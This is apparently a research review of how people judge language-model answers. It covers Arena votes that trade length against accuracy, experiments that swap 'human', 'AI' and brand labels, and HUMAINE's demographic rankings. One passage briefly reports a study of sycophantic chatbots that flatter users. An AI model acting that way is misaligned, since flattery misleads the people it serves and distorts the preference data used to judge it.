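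### Scoring each answer

The votes cover 105 models and come from two periods, June to August 2024 and April to July 2025. Fradkin and colleagues measured thirteen style features: length, numbered lists, bullet lists, headings, bold text, tables, emoji, links, reading ease, positive tone, negative tone, assertive wording and tentative wording.

An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy and was told to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 means every checkable claim is correct and any code would run. A 6 or 7 allows a minor error or an unsupported claim, and a 0 or 1 means the answer is fundamentally wrong or made up. If a request had nothing to check, as with a poem, the judge scored consistency and whether the answer followed the user's instructions. About 40% of answers got a 10. When two answers had different scores, the more accurate one won 58%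 of the time, counting ties as half a win.

### How the model works

The model gives each answer a utility, which measures how much a particular voter likes it. In simplified form,

utility = model effect + (tastes × style features) − (accuracy weight × cost of errors) + chance

The voter picks the answer with the higher utility, or "both are bad" if neither is good enough. Between two acceptable answers, the odds of choosing one over the other depend on the difference in their utilities, measured in logits, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The penalty for errors is zero at an accuracy score of 10 and rises as the score falls. Fradkin and colleagues estimate the size of each step from the votes, so a fall from 3 to 2 can reduce utility more than a fall from 10 to 9.

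Tastes and the accuracy weight depend partly on the prompt. Three numbers summarise each prompt's text according to the style that tends to win on similar prompts. Tastes also vary between users, which makes this a random-coefficients model. It assumes that users' tastes for each feature follow a bell curve, and estimates the curve's centre and width rather than any particular person's tastes.

The votes contain information about the width because a feature that divides people weakens the effect of everything else. In the earlier example of two equal groups with opposite leanings, pooling the votes shrank the better output's lead from 0.4 logits to 0.32. Emoji would have the same effect if half the voters liked them and half disliked them.

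Fradkin and colleagues tested the model on held-out votes. Their baseline used only which model wrote each answer. Adding style and accuracy, with the same weights for everyone, produced about three quarters of the total improvement in fit over that baseline. Letting the weights vary between prompts and users produced the rest.

### Trading length against accuracy

For a user with average tastes and an average prompt, a perfect answer beats an otherwise identical one scored 7 only 57% of the time. An answer scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3. An answer that is one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time.

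These effects are all measured in logits, so they can be added together. The extra length adds 0.39 logits and the drop in accuracy from 10 to 7 subtracts 0.29, so the longer, less accurate answer is ahead by 0.10 logits and wins about 52% of the time. Repeating the calculation with other scores shows where accuracy starts to outweigh length.

| Score of the longer answer, against a shorter answer scored 10 | Cost of its errors (logits) | Longer answer's win rate |
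|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 56% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 52% |
| 6 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.76 | 41% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 29% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 8% |

One standard deviation is a large difference in length. The model uses the logarithm of length, and a tenth of answers have fewer than about 81 tokens and a tenth have more than about 1,700. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, an increase of one standard deviation makes an answer about three times as long. Doubling the length would then add about 0.23 logits, roughly what an answer loses when its score falls from 10 to 8.

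How much length can offset errors depends on the prompt. On prompts where long, heavily formatted answers tend to win (one standard deviation above average on the first prompt score), the penalty for errors is 42% smaller and the benefit of length is larger. The longer answer scored 7 wins about 59% of the time on these prompts, compared with about 43% on prompts one standard deviation below average.

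Users also differ in how much weight they put on accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% put no weight on it, but this figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers errors. Without that assumption, the model fits about as well, and it estimates that 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. A version with three types of user predicts the held-back votes better than either of these models. In this version, 35% of users put almost no weight on accuracy, 48% put about a fifth of the average weight on it, and 17% put more than five times the average. Most users would therefore choose the longer answer scored 7, while a minority would firmly reject it, so the 52% describes hardly anyone.

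### Errors in the accuracy score

A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, rescored the answers from 1,400 votes. When Fradkin and colleagues grouped the scores into low, middle and high, the two judges agreed on an estimated 81% of answers. But of the answers the first judge scored in the middle group, the second judge scored only 46% in that group.

Random errors in the scores make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.76. If their errors are independent and equally large, a simple regression would understate the effect of accuracy by about a quarter. The true effect of a drop from 10 to 7 would be nearer 0.38 logits than 0.29, and the longer answer would have almost no advantage. If both judges miss the same mistakes in the answers, the correction should be larger. Random errors could also make some users seem indifferent to accuracy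 when they actually disagree with the judge's score.

Voters can also miss mistakes. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed may not know that the answer is off by a year. A vote for that answer shows that the voter didn't notice the error, which is different from valuing its style over its accuracy.

The value of length is also uncertain, because the judge ignored helpfulness. If a longer answer covers a case that the shorter one leaves out, both can score 10, and the estimated effect of length then includes the value of the extra coverage. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) acknowledges this problem in an earlier model of votes from the same two periods. Caoui used each model's benchmark results instead of accuracy scores for individual answers, so the estimated taste for length could include both completeness and accuracy. Fradkin and colleagues have removed much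 of the influence of accuracy, but that of completeness remains. Their figure of 0.39 logits is therefore a poor estimate of how much voters like length for its own sake.

### Tastes that cancel in the average

Some features have little effect on average because they divide users almost evenly.

| Feature | Average effect (logits) | Standard deviation across users | Users with the opposite taste |
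|---|---|---|---|
| Length (one standard deviation more) | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |

The last column gives the share of the bell curve that lies on the opposite side of zero from the mean. An answer with emoji wins 52% of the time with an average user, 75% with a user whose liking for emoji is one standard deviation above average, and 29% with a user one standard deviation below. Arena's 2025 regression put the effect of emoji close to zero, which could mean that nobody cares about them or that nearly as many people dislike them as like them. These estimates favour the second explanation.

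Caoui's estimates imply that 47% of users dislike emoji and 40% prefer no table. This shows that the division among users doesn't depend on how the analyst measures accuracy, though it isn't an independent replication because both models use many of the same votes. The estimates for length are less stable. Caoui's imply that about a quarter of users prefer shorter answers, compared with 9% in the newer study. Part of the gap may arise because Caoui appears to use the number of tokens rather than its logarithm.

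Style control estimates a single effect of each feature for all voters, so it can't remove these opposing tastes. They cancel out in a model's overall rating only if people who like emoji and people who dislike them cast similar numbers of votes.

Some of what the model estimates as differences in taste may be differences in what users need for a particular prompt. Each Arena prompt gets one vote, and the model treats every vote as if it came from a different person. A user who wants a table when comparing phones but not when asking for a eulogy would look like two people with opposite tastes. The three prompt scores account for some of these differences in need, but the estimated spread of tastes includes any they miss.

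Another pattern in Arena votes fits the idea of varied tastes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that the log-odds in votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts. The effect was weaker between different sizes of a model. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, when their results against other models implied 60.3%. Related models write alike, so their answers mostly share the features that divide voters, and the remaining differences count for more. But similar answers may also be easier for any one person to compare, and Arena's data can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, some of the spread that Fradkin and colleagues attribute to taste comes from how people compare answers.

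### Model effects and brand

Each of the 105 models has its own effect, which captures whatever makes its answers more or less popular after the adjustment for style and accuracy. Arena hides the models' names, so seeing a name can't directly raise this effect. Voters who recognise a model by its manner could still raise it, as could helpful explanations, good jokes or anything else the thirteen features leave out.

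A model that scores ten points higher on a benchmark index tends to have a model effect 0.12 logits higher, enough to win 53% of votes. In a simpler version of the analysis, controlling for style and accuracy reduced this figure from 0.25 to 0.11. Style and accuracy features therefore account for more than half of the advantage of capable models, and some of these features are signs of quality. The index, context window and reasoning together explain 39% of the variation in model effects. The other 61% could reflect quality that benchmarks miss, a manner that people like, or chance.

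A model effect is also an average over users. If all voters recognised a company's style, but half favoured it and half voted against it, the effect could be zero. The choice model has no term for a user's attachment to a company.

Outside Arena, users can be strongly attached to a particular model. Caoui notes that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after releasing the more capable GPT-5 because users still preferred the older model, and attributes this preference to its style. Blind votes could show whether people prefer GPT-4o's answers, but measuring the effect of its name would require showing the name to only some voters.

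### Rankings for individual users

Ranking the models separately for each user is a more direct way to study differences in taste. *Personalized Benchmarking* did this for 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times. The correlation between these individual rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo.

Both figures come from the same votes, so a difference in taste can't explain the gap between them. The researchers suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences. It is also more sensitive to luck. Their Elo ratings all start at the same value and move by at most 32 points per vote, which keeps a short record from producing an extreme rating. In a Bradley–Terry fit without a similar limit, a model that wins its only two contests can receive an arbitrarily high strength estimate.

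Users made only 59 queries on average across 20 models, which gives each model about six contests per user if they were spread evenly. Suppose everyone had identical tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.7 logits. With six contests per model, the standard error of a model's estimated strength would be about 0.9 logits, and a user's ranking would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the true one. Much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation could therefore be noise, even under Elo.

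The researchers also predicted users' ratings from the topics and writing style of their prompts, which reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry compared with giving everyone the average ratings. But they tested the predictions on only 18 users and chose each predictor's design by its results on those same users, so the improvement looks larger than it would be for new users. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves would be a better test. If a user's two rankings are no more similar to each other than to other people's, there is little evidence of lasting personal taste.

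A stable personal ranking could still reflect quality, since a programmer and a novelist may need different models. Voters who use different languages may too. According to *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Grok-4 was among the top five models overall but ranked 52nd among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. Fradkin and colleagues used only English votes, which avoids confusing models' language ability with voters' taste but limits the results to English.

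### Older models and rising standards

The votes are from 2024 and 2025, and Fradkin and colleagues note that the latest models are much better. If newer models make fewer factual errors, more pairs of answers will be equally accurate, and voters will choose by style more often even if their tastes haven't changed.

Voters' standards may change as well. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tracked votes on pairs of unchanged models from May 2023 to August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, so voters became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which answer was better.

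Fradkin and colleagues combine votes from two years and hold the standard for an acceptable answer fixed over that time. This could distort estimates that rely on "both are bad" votes, including the estimate of how much tastes vary. The exchange rate between length and accuracy is probably less affected, because it concerns a choice between two answers.

### Counting taste as value

Fradkin and colleagues wanted to know how much users would gain from answers matched to their tastes, so they counted satisfying any taste as a benefit. They simulated a service that gets answers from ten models and shows each user the one they would like best. Its choice would beat the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single model for the average user, 65% of the time. A service that chose based on the prompt but not the user's tastes would do so 54% of the time. The personalised service would also choose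 less capable models, with an average benchmark score of 63 compared with 70 for Gemini.

Telling Gemini what a user likes would work about as well, with a win rate of 68%. Nearly all of that gain comes from links, emoji, tables and length, and changes in accuracy contribute little. The choice model counts links in an answer's favour whether or not they work, and if links were worth nothing the win rate would fall to 61%. These win rates are predictions from the estimated tastes, and no new voters judged the personalised answers.

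The model gives the same value to a table that helps someone compare options and to one that merely looks thorough. Caoui's estimates have the same limitation. Caoui attributes 61% of the increase in value to users between July 2024 and July 2025 to more capable models and 39% to style. Style's share was 44% for practical advice and 29% for coding. But Caoui counts length as style, and the average answer grew from 563 to 995 tokens between the two sets of votes. If the longer answers were more complete, some of the gain that Caoui attributes to style was an improvement in quality.

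## Experiments that change the label or the presentation and keep the substance

Fradkin and colleagues had to estimate the value of length and accuracy from votes on answers that also differed in many other ways. An experimenter can avoid this problem by keeping the text fixed and changing only its label. The experimenter randomly assigns raters to see the text with no source, its true source, or a false one. This makes the groups alike on average, so any difference in their votes comes from the label or from chance.

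### Party against grades

In *Fear and Loathing Across Party Lines* (2015), Iyengar and Westwood tested how party affects a nonpolitical decision. They told participants that a committee awarding a scholarship, funded by a $30,000 gift, could not decide between two high school seniors. One student was president of the Young Democrats and the other of the Young Republicans. The researchers randomly assigned each student a grade average of 3.5 or 4.0.

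About 80% of Democrats and Republicans chose the student from their own party. The table gives the estimated chance that Democrats and independents would choose the Republican student.

| Student with better grades | Democrats choosing the Republican | Independents choosing the Republican |
|---|---|---|
| The Republican | 30% | 50% |
| Neither | 21% | 42% |
| The Democrat | 14% | 33% |

Even when the Republican had better grades, 70% of Democrats chose the Democrat. Republicans probably behaved similarly, but the article gives their chance of choosing a better-qualified Democrat as 15%, with an interval of 16% to 35%, so one of these numbers must be a misprint.

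Iyengar and Westwood found no statistically significant effect of grades on these choices and concluded that party "simply trumped academic excellence". Their estimates allow a milder reading, in which grades matter but party matters more. Among Democrats, half a grade point moves the choice by about 0.5 logits, and party moves it by about 1.3. With only 255 Democrats spread over four combinations of grades, the experiment could not reliably detect a grade effect of about 0.5 logits.

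Other participants chose between a white student and a Black student, with no party mentioned. White participants clearly responded to grades. An estimated 29% chose the white student when his grades were lower, 42% when the grades were equal and 64% when his were higher. The party task also avoids a problem that courts face with precinct totals, because both students were white and their race cannot explain the choices.

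### "Human" and "AI" labels

Many researchers have used the same approach to study how people react to AI writing. Raters choose between a passage that a person wrote and one that a model wrote. The most informative designs hide the sources from one group of raters, give another group the correct labels and give a third group swapped labels. Let *q* be the human passage's advantage in logits without labels, and let *L* be the extra pull of the label "human" over the label "AI". Then

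advantage with correct labels = *q* + *L*

advantage with swapped labels = *q* − *L*

Half the difference between the two results is *L*, and their average is *q*. Swapping the labels cancels their effect in the average, provided that they affect both passages equally, whereas an analyst who compares two groups of voters has to assume that the groups' leanings cancel out. The average *q* still includes any taste for one passage's style, so it is not a pure measure of quality.

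Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgements from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one of three tasks, workers judged whether a Wikipedia introduction or an AI rewrite of it was more readable. They chose the human text 48.8% of the time without labels, 64.8% with correct labels and 31.6% with swapped labels. These rates give an *L* of about 0.69 logits and a *q* of about −0.08, close to the −0.05 from the group without labels.

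The results for news summaries and persuasive writing were similar. Zhu and colleagues describe the preference for the human label as "over 30%", but this is a relative increase, and correct labels raised the human text's share of votes by 15 or 16 percentage points. Before choosing, members of the blind group had to guess which text a person had written, so they were also thinking about authorship.

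In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) found a smaller effect for literary writing. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles, and had GPT-4 write versions in 30 of those styles. They asked 556 people which version matched the intended style better. Participants chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with swapped labels, so *L* was about 0.28 logits.

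The effect was smaller still for ordinary questions. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content—Until They Know It's AI* (Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues, 2025), 846 participants chose between a human answer and one from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Llama for 25 popular questions from Quora and Stack Overflow. They picked the human answer 29% of the time without labels and 33% with correct labels. A simple calculation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.6 to 6.5 percentage points for this increase, which is probably too narrow because each person judged several pairs. Participants still chose the AI answer most of the time when they knew the source, perhaps partly because the AI answers were longer.

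Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found that an AI label lowered ratings only slightly. Participants rated advice to a friend facing a possible breakup. People wrote half the texts and GPT-4 wrote the other half, but each participant saw the same label on every text, regardless of who wrote it. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the AI label lowered ratings of overall quality by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale compared with the human label, which did not meet the study's strict threshold for statistical significance. In the second experiment, with 500 people, the difference was 0.31 points, or 0.26 standard deviations.

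The true author affected ratings more than the label did. In the second experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 0.59 points higher than human advice. But "overall quality" meant how satisfied participants would be to receive the advice, so these ratings measure preference and do not show that GPT-4's advice was better.

The results are easier to compare when expressed as the chance that a text labeled human beats an equally popular one labeled AI.

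| Study | Material | Chance of winning with the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Rewrites, summaries and persuasive writing | 66% to 69% |
| Haverals and Martin | Literary styles | 57% |
| Festor and colleagues, second experiment | Relationship advice | 57% |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment | Relationship advice | 54% |
| Parshakov and colleagues | Popular questions | 54% |

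The figures for the advice experiments are approximate, because they convert average ratings into the chance that one rating is higher than another.

### Why the results differ

Some labels are easier to overlook than others. In the first advice experiment, Festor and colleagues excluded 288 of the 931 participants, who could not correctly recall the instructions about authorship. In the second, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added a picture of a person or a robot. The penalty nearly doubled, though some of the increase could be due to chance.

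The exclusions are also a weakness, because removing people for something they did after the experiment began can make randomly assigned groups differ. The exclusions left 268 people in the AI-label group, 218 in the human-label group and 155 in the group without a label.

A label may also have more influence when raters have few other reasons to prefer one text. Zhu and colleagues' workers compared texts of similar length that were about equally popular in the blind test, and the labels "Human Generated" and "AI Generated" gave them an easy way to choose. Parshakov and colleagues' participants had a clearer preference without labels, choosing the AI answer 71% of the time.

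The measured effect of a label also depends on what it is compared with. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge fallacies, comments received an average overall rating of 3.91 with a human label, 3.15 with an AI label and 3.11 with no label. The gap between the two labels therefore came from the human label raising ratings, not from the AI label lowering them. A study that compared the AI label only with no label would have found almost no effect.

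Two experiments compared live chatbots with and without an AI label and found almost no difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the label had little or no effect on how far a chatbot changed people's opinions or how warmly they felt towards it, although 97.8% of them remembered the label. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), ratings with a basic AI label were statistically indistinguishable from ratings without one, but a more specific warning about the chatbot's flattery and its possible effects lowered ratings of its answers by 0.14 standard deviations. People talking to a chatbot probably already know what it is, so a basic label gives them no new information.

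In the first advice experiment, texts without a label scored nearly as well as texts with the human label, the opposite of the pattern in *Label Over Logic?*. Festor and colleagues had chosen texts that earlier readers found especially human, so participants may have assumed that a person wrote the unlabeled ones.

Readers may also care more about authorship in creative work. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes research in which people thought less of creative writing when they learned that AI had produced all or part of it, and this reaction was hard to reduce. Yet readers can dislike the label and still like the text. In *Bot or not*, a study of 1,498 adults, participants rated a story higher if AI had written it, and also if they believed a person had written it.

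### Company and model names

Both answers in a chatbot arena come from AI, so a general dislike of AI gives neither an advantage. A company's name could give one an advantage, but there is little evidence on how brands affect human raters. Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people compare the same answers with their true names (such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek), with false names, and with the names hidden.

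The closest test, in *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026), had 403 US adults debate with GPT-4o under an invented brand. Half were told it was DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and half that it was ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. GPT-4o argued against each participant's opinion on either government surveillance or social media. Average agreement with GPT-4o's side rose from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the brand made no significant difference to the rise. Before the debate, participants trusted the Chinese-branded chatbot's intentions and integrity less, by 0.26 standard deviations, but rated its competence the same.

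This result leaves room for a brand effect in chatbot rankings. Liu and colleagues could rule out only effects larger than 0.28 standard deviations. If a name affected votes that strongly, the model carrying it would win about 58% of contests against an equal model, a lead of about 55 points on Arena's scale. People can also be persuaded by a chatbot they would not vote for, and an invented name has no loyal users.

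AI judges respond to real model names. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts for ten titles and then choose the best post for each title. False names shifted the votes by up to 50 percentage points and the quality ratings by up to 12. Posts did better when labeled Claude and worse when labeled Gemini, even when Gemini was the judge. The size of these shifts is uncertain because the study used only 30 posts and three judges. The shifts are also a poor guide to how human raters would respond, because AI judges can be more sensitive to labels. When Haverals and Martin replaced correct labels with swapped ones, the AI version's share of votes rose by 34.3 points among AI judges and 13.7 points among people.

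An arena could measure how brand names affect votes by showing some voters the correct model names and others swapped names, and it would need fairly few votes. Suppose one company's name gives a model an advantage of 0.1 logits, or about 17 rating points, over another's. If the two models are equally good, the first company's model would win 52.5% of votes with correct names and 47.5% with swapped names. About 1,600 votes in each condition would give the arena an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The arena would have to mislead some visitors until they voted, then tell them the truth.

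### Planted errors and changes of tone

An experimenter can change an answer's label without editing the text, but changing its tone, length or accuracy means editing the text itself. Wu and Aji (2025) created answers with deliberate flaws for *Style Over Substance* and had crowd workers, experts and AI judges rate them. Answers with factual errors received better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors.

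The raters may have cared more about polish than about truth, or they may have missed the errors. Wu and Aji also tried scoring each aspect of an answer separately instead of asking for a single verdict. This improved the AI judges' evaluations, especially of factual accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'. The crowd workers probably missed many of the errors, since a separate score for accuracy should have helped if they had noticed the errors but given them little weight.

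The ranking of the flaws also depends on how serious each one is. An answer with one wrong date may be more useful than one that leaves out half of what the user asked for. Brevity in this experiment is therefore partly a matter of quality, as length was in the lawyers' comparisons.

*When Should I Trust This?* (2026) offers more direct evidence that people miss errors. Participants saw correct and incorrect chatbot answers with different indicators of reliability, such as a confidence label, a confidence percentage or a source label. Before they learned which answers were correct, they trusted the correct ones only 0.08 standard deviations more. Replacing a confidence percentage with a confidence label changed trust by 0.13 standard deviations. After participants learned which answers were correct, correctness had the largest effect on trust, and the effects of the indicators largely disappeared.

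These participants cared about accuracy once they could see it, so some of the Arena users who seem indifferent to accuracy may be unable to judge it.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed language models to write more or less assertively and found that raters were less likely to notice factual errors in the assertive answers. A rater may vote for a confident answer because they like the tone or because they take it as a sign that the answer is right. Asking raters to check for errors doesn't remove the second effect, since the tone also influences the check. The models in this study wrote a new answer for each instruction, so the content may have changed along with the tone.

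Headings and bold type are easier to isolate because a website can remove them without changing the words. The experiments above did not test them. An arena could show half its voters answer A with formatting and answer B without it, and show the other half the reverse, just as researchers swap source labels. This could measure how much of the advantage associated with bold text in compar:IA's votes comes from the bolding itself.

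### From one cue to a share of all votes

Each of these experiments measures the effect of one cue in one setting. How many votes the cue changes also depends on how often the two answers differ in it. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.3 logits, which raises a win rate from 50% to 57.4%, but only one pair in ten differs in tone. The tone then changes about 0.7% of all votes. A cue that adds only 0.1 logits changes 2.5% of votes if the two answers differ in it in every pair.

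An analyst can't add up the effects from separate experiments, because someone who has already chosen an answer for its length may ignore its tone, and someone who recognises a favourite model may ignore both.

Opposite leanings can also cancel out, as they seem to for emoji on Arena. In the scholarship experiment, 21% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans would choose the Republican student when grades were equal. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, he would get 50% of the votes, the same as if nobody cared about party. Researchers testing the effect of model names should therefore ask raters which chatbots they use before showing them any names.

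## HUMAINE: differences between age, ethnic and political groups

HUMAINE records who its raters are, so unlike compar:IA, it can be used to check whether different groups prefer different models. Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online studies, built it for this purpose. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports how 23,404 people in the UK and US compared 28 language models without seeing the models' names. All three researchers work for Prolific.

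### How the study worked

Petrova and colleagues recruited people to fill 22 groups. The US and UK each had three age bands (18–34, 35–54, and 55 and over) and four ethnic groups. The US also had three political groups, and the UK had five. A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat, for example, belongs to three groups.

Participants chose their own topic and wrote to two models at once. Both models received the same messages, so neither had an easier conversation, but a follow-up question about one model's answer may not fit the other's. After at least three turns (median six), participants chose the better model or a tie on five questions: task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, trust and safety, and the overall winner.

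The 119,890 recorded judgements come from about 24,000 comparisons, roughly one per person. That is enough to compare groups, but we can learn almost nothing from it about individual users' lasting tastes.

### Crediting a preference to the right group

The ranking model extends Bradley–Terry. Each language model has a baseline skill, plus an adjustment for each group of raters. For a particular rater,

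η = (skill of A − skill of B) + (A's adjustments − B's adjustments) / √3

A model's adjustments are the sum of three numbers, one each for the rater's age group, ethnic group and political group. Dividing by √3 keeps the three together on the same scale as one. The chances of each result are then

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^−η / Z

where Z is the sum of the three numerators and ν is larger for questions that produce more ties. Among votes that aren't ties, the odds that A wins are e^2η, so one unit of η equals two logits.

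Estimating all the adjustments together allows the model to separate preferences associated with age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose A wins 60% of votes from younger raters and 40% from older ones, whatever their party. If 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans are young, A wins 54% of votes from Democrats and 46% from Republicans. Within each age group, Democrats and Republicans vote alike, so the model attributes this gap to age rather than party.

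This works only if the sample includes enough young Republicans and older Democrats. HUMAINE has just 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK, for example. Courts face the same difficulty when race and party overlap. The effect of a variable missing from the equation can also appear in the adjustments for other variables. If older raters have less education than younger ones, a preference that comes from education may appear as an age adjustment. The equation has no term for country either, so a difference between British and American raters can only appear as an age, ethnic or political difference.

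To avoid overinterpreting small samples, the model in Prolific's *HUMAINE* (2025) shrinks group adjustments towards zero unless the groups on an axis differ consistently. The strength of this shrinkage is set separately for age, ethnicity and politics. Under the model's prior, a typical adjustment is only about 0.1 logits.

Adding the three adjustments also assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on a Labour supporter as on a Conservative. Petrova and colleagues checked this indirectly, by looking at how often people called a tie. In the US, combinations of age and politics accounted for 7% of the variation in tie rates beyond their separate effects. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, the figure was 50%, though some of those combinations had very few raters. The check does not show whether the assumption holds for people's preferences between models.

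### Census weights

Petrova and colleagues aimed for groups of similar size, which gives small groups more influence than they have in the population. The final ranking corrects for this by averaging each model's adjustments according to the groups' shares of the population:

population skill = baseline skill + (weighted averages of the age, ethnic and political adjustments) / √3

Suppose a model has adjustments of +0.3 among the youngest raters, 0 in the middle group and −0.3 among the oldest. Against an equally good model with no age pattern, it wins 59% of decisive votes from the youngest raters and 41% from the oldest. If the three groups make up 28%, 32% and 40% of adults, the weighted average adjustment is −0.036. This lowers the model's score by 0.04 logits, or about 7 points on Arena's scale. Weighting can therefore leave a ranking almost unchanged even when groups clearly disagree.

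The weights for age and ethnicity can come from the census, but neither country's census asks about party. Petrova and colleagues don't name another source for the political weights.

Weighting also assumes that the people who joined the study resemble others in their group. Giving older participants more weight, for example, doesn't correct for ways they differ from other people their age. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* compares a US sample from Prolific with a nationally representative one, both from 2024. The Prolific sample closely matched the census on age and sex, but its members were more educated, more liberal and more experienced with AI.

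An analyst can also protect groups without choosing one set of weights. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a mixture of models, from which each user would get one at random. The mixture is chosen to make the win rate in the worst-served group as high as possible. With HUMAINE's raters grouped by ethnicity, this improved results for the worst-served groups and modestly worsened them for the best-served. With Arena's votes grouped by language, the mixture included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model favoured in the pooled data. The method does not separate affinity from quality, because it protects a group's tastes as readily as its needs.

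### Where the groups differed

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided raters most. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium shows the largest reported contrast. It ranked 1st among US adults under 35 and 5th among those aged 55 and over. In the UK it fell from 2nd to 10th. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older raters, coming first in both countries.

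A shift in rank can exaggerate a disagreement, because many lower-ranked models were too close to tell apart, and a small change in strength could move one of them several places. Some movement is also due to chance, since each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or fewer than 200 for each model. But chance should affect all three axes to a similar extent, so it is unlikely to explain why age stands out.

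Petrova and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is insufficient. In an earlier, more restrained post, Prolific acknowledged that the group differences were not large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking. Both can be true, because a model can lead overall without being every group's favourite.

Tie rates varied more between questions than between groups. Raters called a tie in 10% of votes on the overall winner and 65% of votes on trust and safety. They may have found the models equally trustworthy, or the question may not have applied. Most conversations were requests for information, often about subjects such as sport or cooking, which seldom test a model's ethics. The high tie rate on trust and safety is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally safe.

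### Taste, questions or judgement

Several differences between age groups could produce the same age adjustment. Younger adults may prefer Magistral's manner, which would be affinity. They may also ask about different things, and Magistral may give better answers on those subjects. Or the age groups may differ in how well they spot mistakes.

People of different ages probably ask language models different questions. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of public use, found that age was the most consistent predictor of what regular users did with language models. Each additional ten years of age was associated with 26% lower odds of using one for personal and emotional support.

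*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, by Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, shows a similar pattern in conversations. They surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 conversations that 1,396 of them had with 21 language models. Older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did. Kirk and colleagues tested whether traits such as age, gender, religion and birthplace predicted each of 22 topics, and 11% of the associations were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%. They warn that such differences can distort comparisons of models, since a group may rate a model poorly only because its members ask about the model's weak subjects.

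Kirk and colleagues found that people who had asked nearly the same thing, such as whether God exists, still preferred different answers, so different questions don't explain every disagreement.

HUMAINE's data would allow a similar check. Petrova and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to classify each conversation by subject and type of task, so an analyst could compare younger and older raters within a subject such as cooking or health. If the age gap disappeared, the two groups probably differed because they asked different questions. Petrova and colleagues left the role of topics and task difficulty to later studies.

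The age groups may also judge differently, since raters aged 55 and over called a tie on task performance 39% of the time, compared with 32% for those under 35. Older raters may find it harder to see which answer is better, or they may need a bigger difference before they choose. Random uncertainty would narrow the gaps between models but not change their order, so it can't by itself explain why Magistral ranks lower among older raters while Gemini ranks higher. Missing one particular kind of error could change the order.

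The question about task performance can't show which group judges better, because a rater who likes a model's tone may also rate its reasoning higher. GPT-4.1 scored how far each conversation achieved the user's goal, but it gave 93% of them one of the top two marks, which leaves little variation to compare with the votes. Prolific's *Leaderboards* describes a newer project, HUMAINE Health, in which practising clinicians check the health advice of models that the public has judged. Comparing the clinicians' assessments with the public's judgments could show which groups' preferences follow medical accuracy.

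### The part that all groups share

Even fully accounting for the age differences would not explain baseline skill. The model centres the adjustments within each axis by subtracting their average, so that they add up to zero. Whatever the groups have in common becomes part of skill.

Suppose a language model is no better than its rivals, but its style gives it an advantage of 0.8 logits among young raters, 0.5 among middle-aged raters and 0.2 among older raters. Centring gives an estimated skill of 0.5 and group adjustments of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. It would give the same estimates for a model that really was better by 0.5 logits and whose style appealed to some groups and put off others by amounts that cancelled out. Centring therefore assumes that the groups' leanings cancel out.

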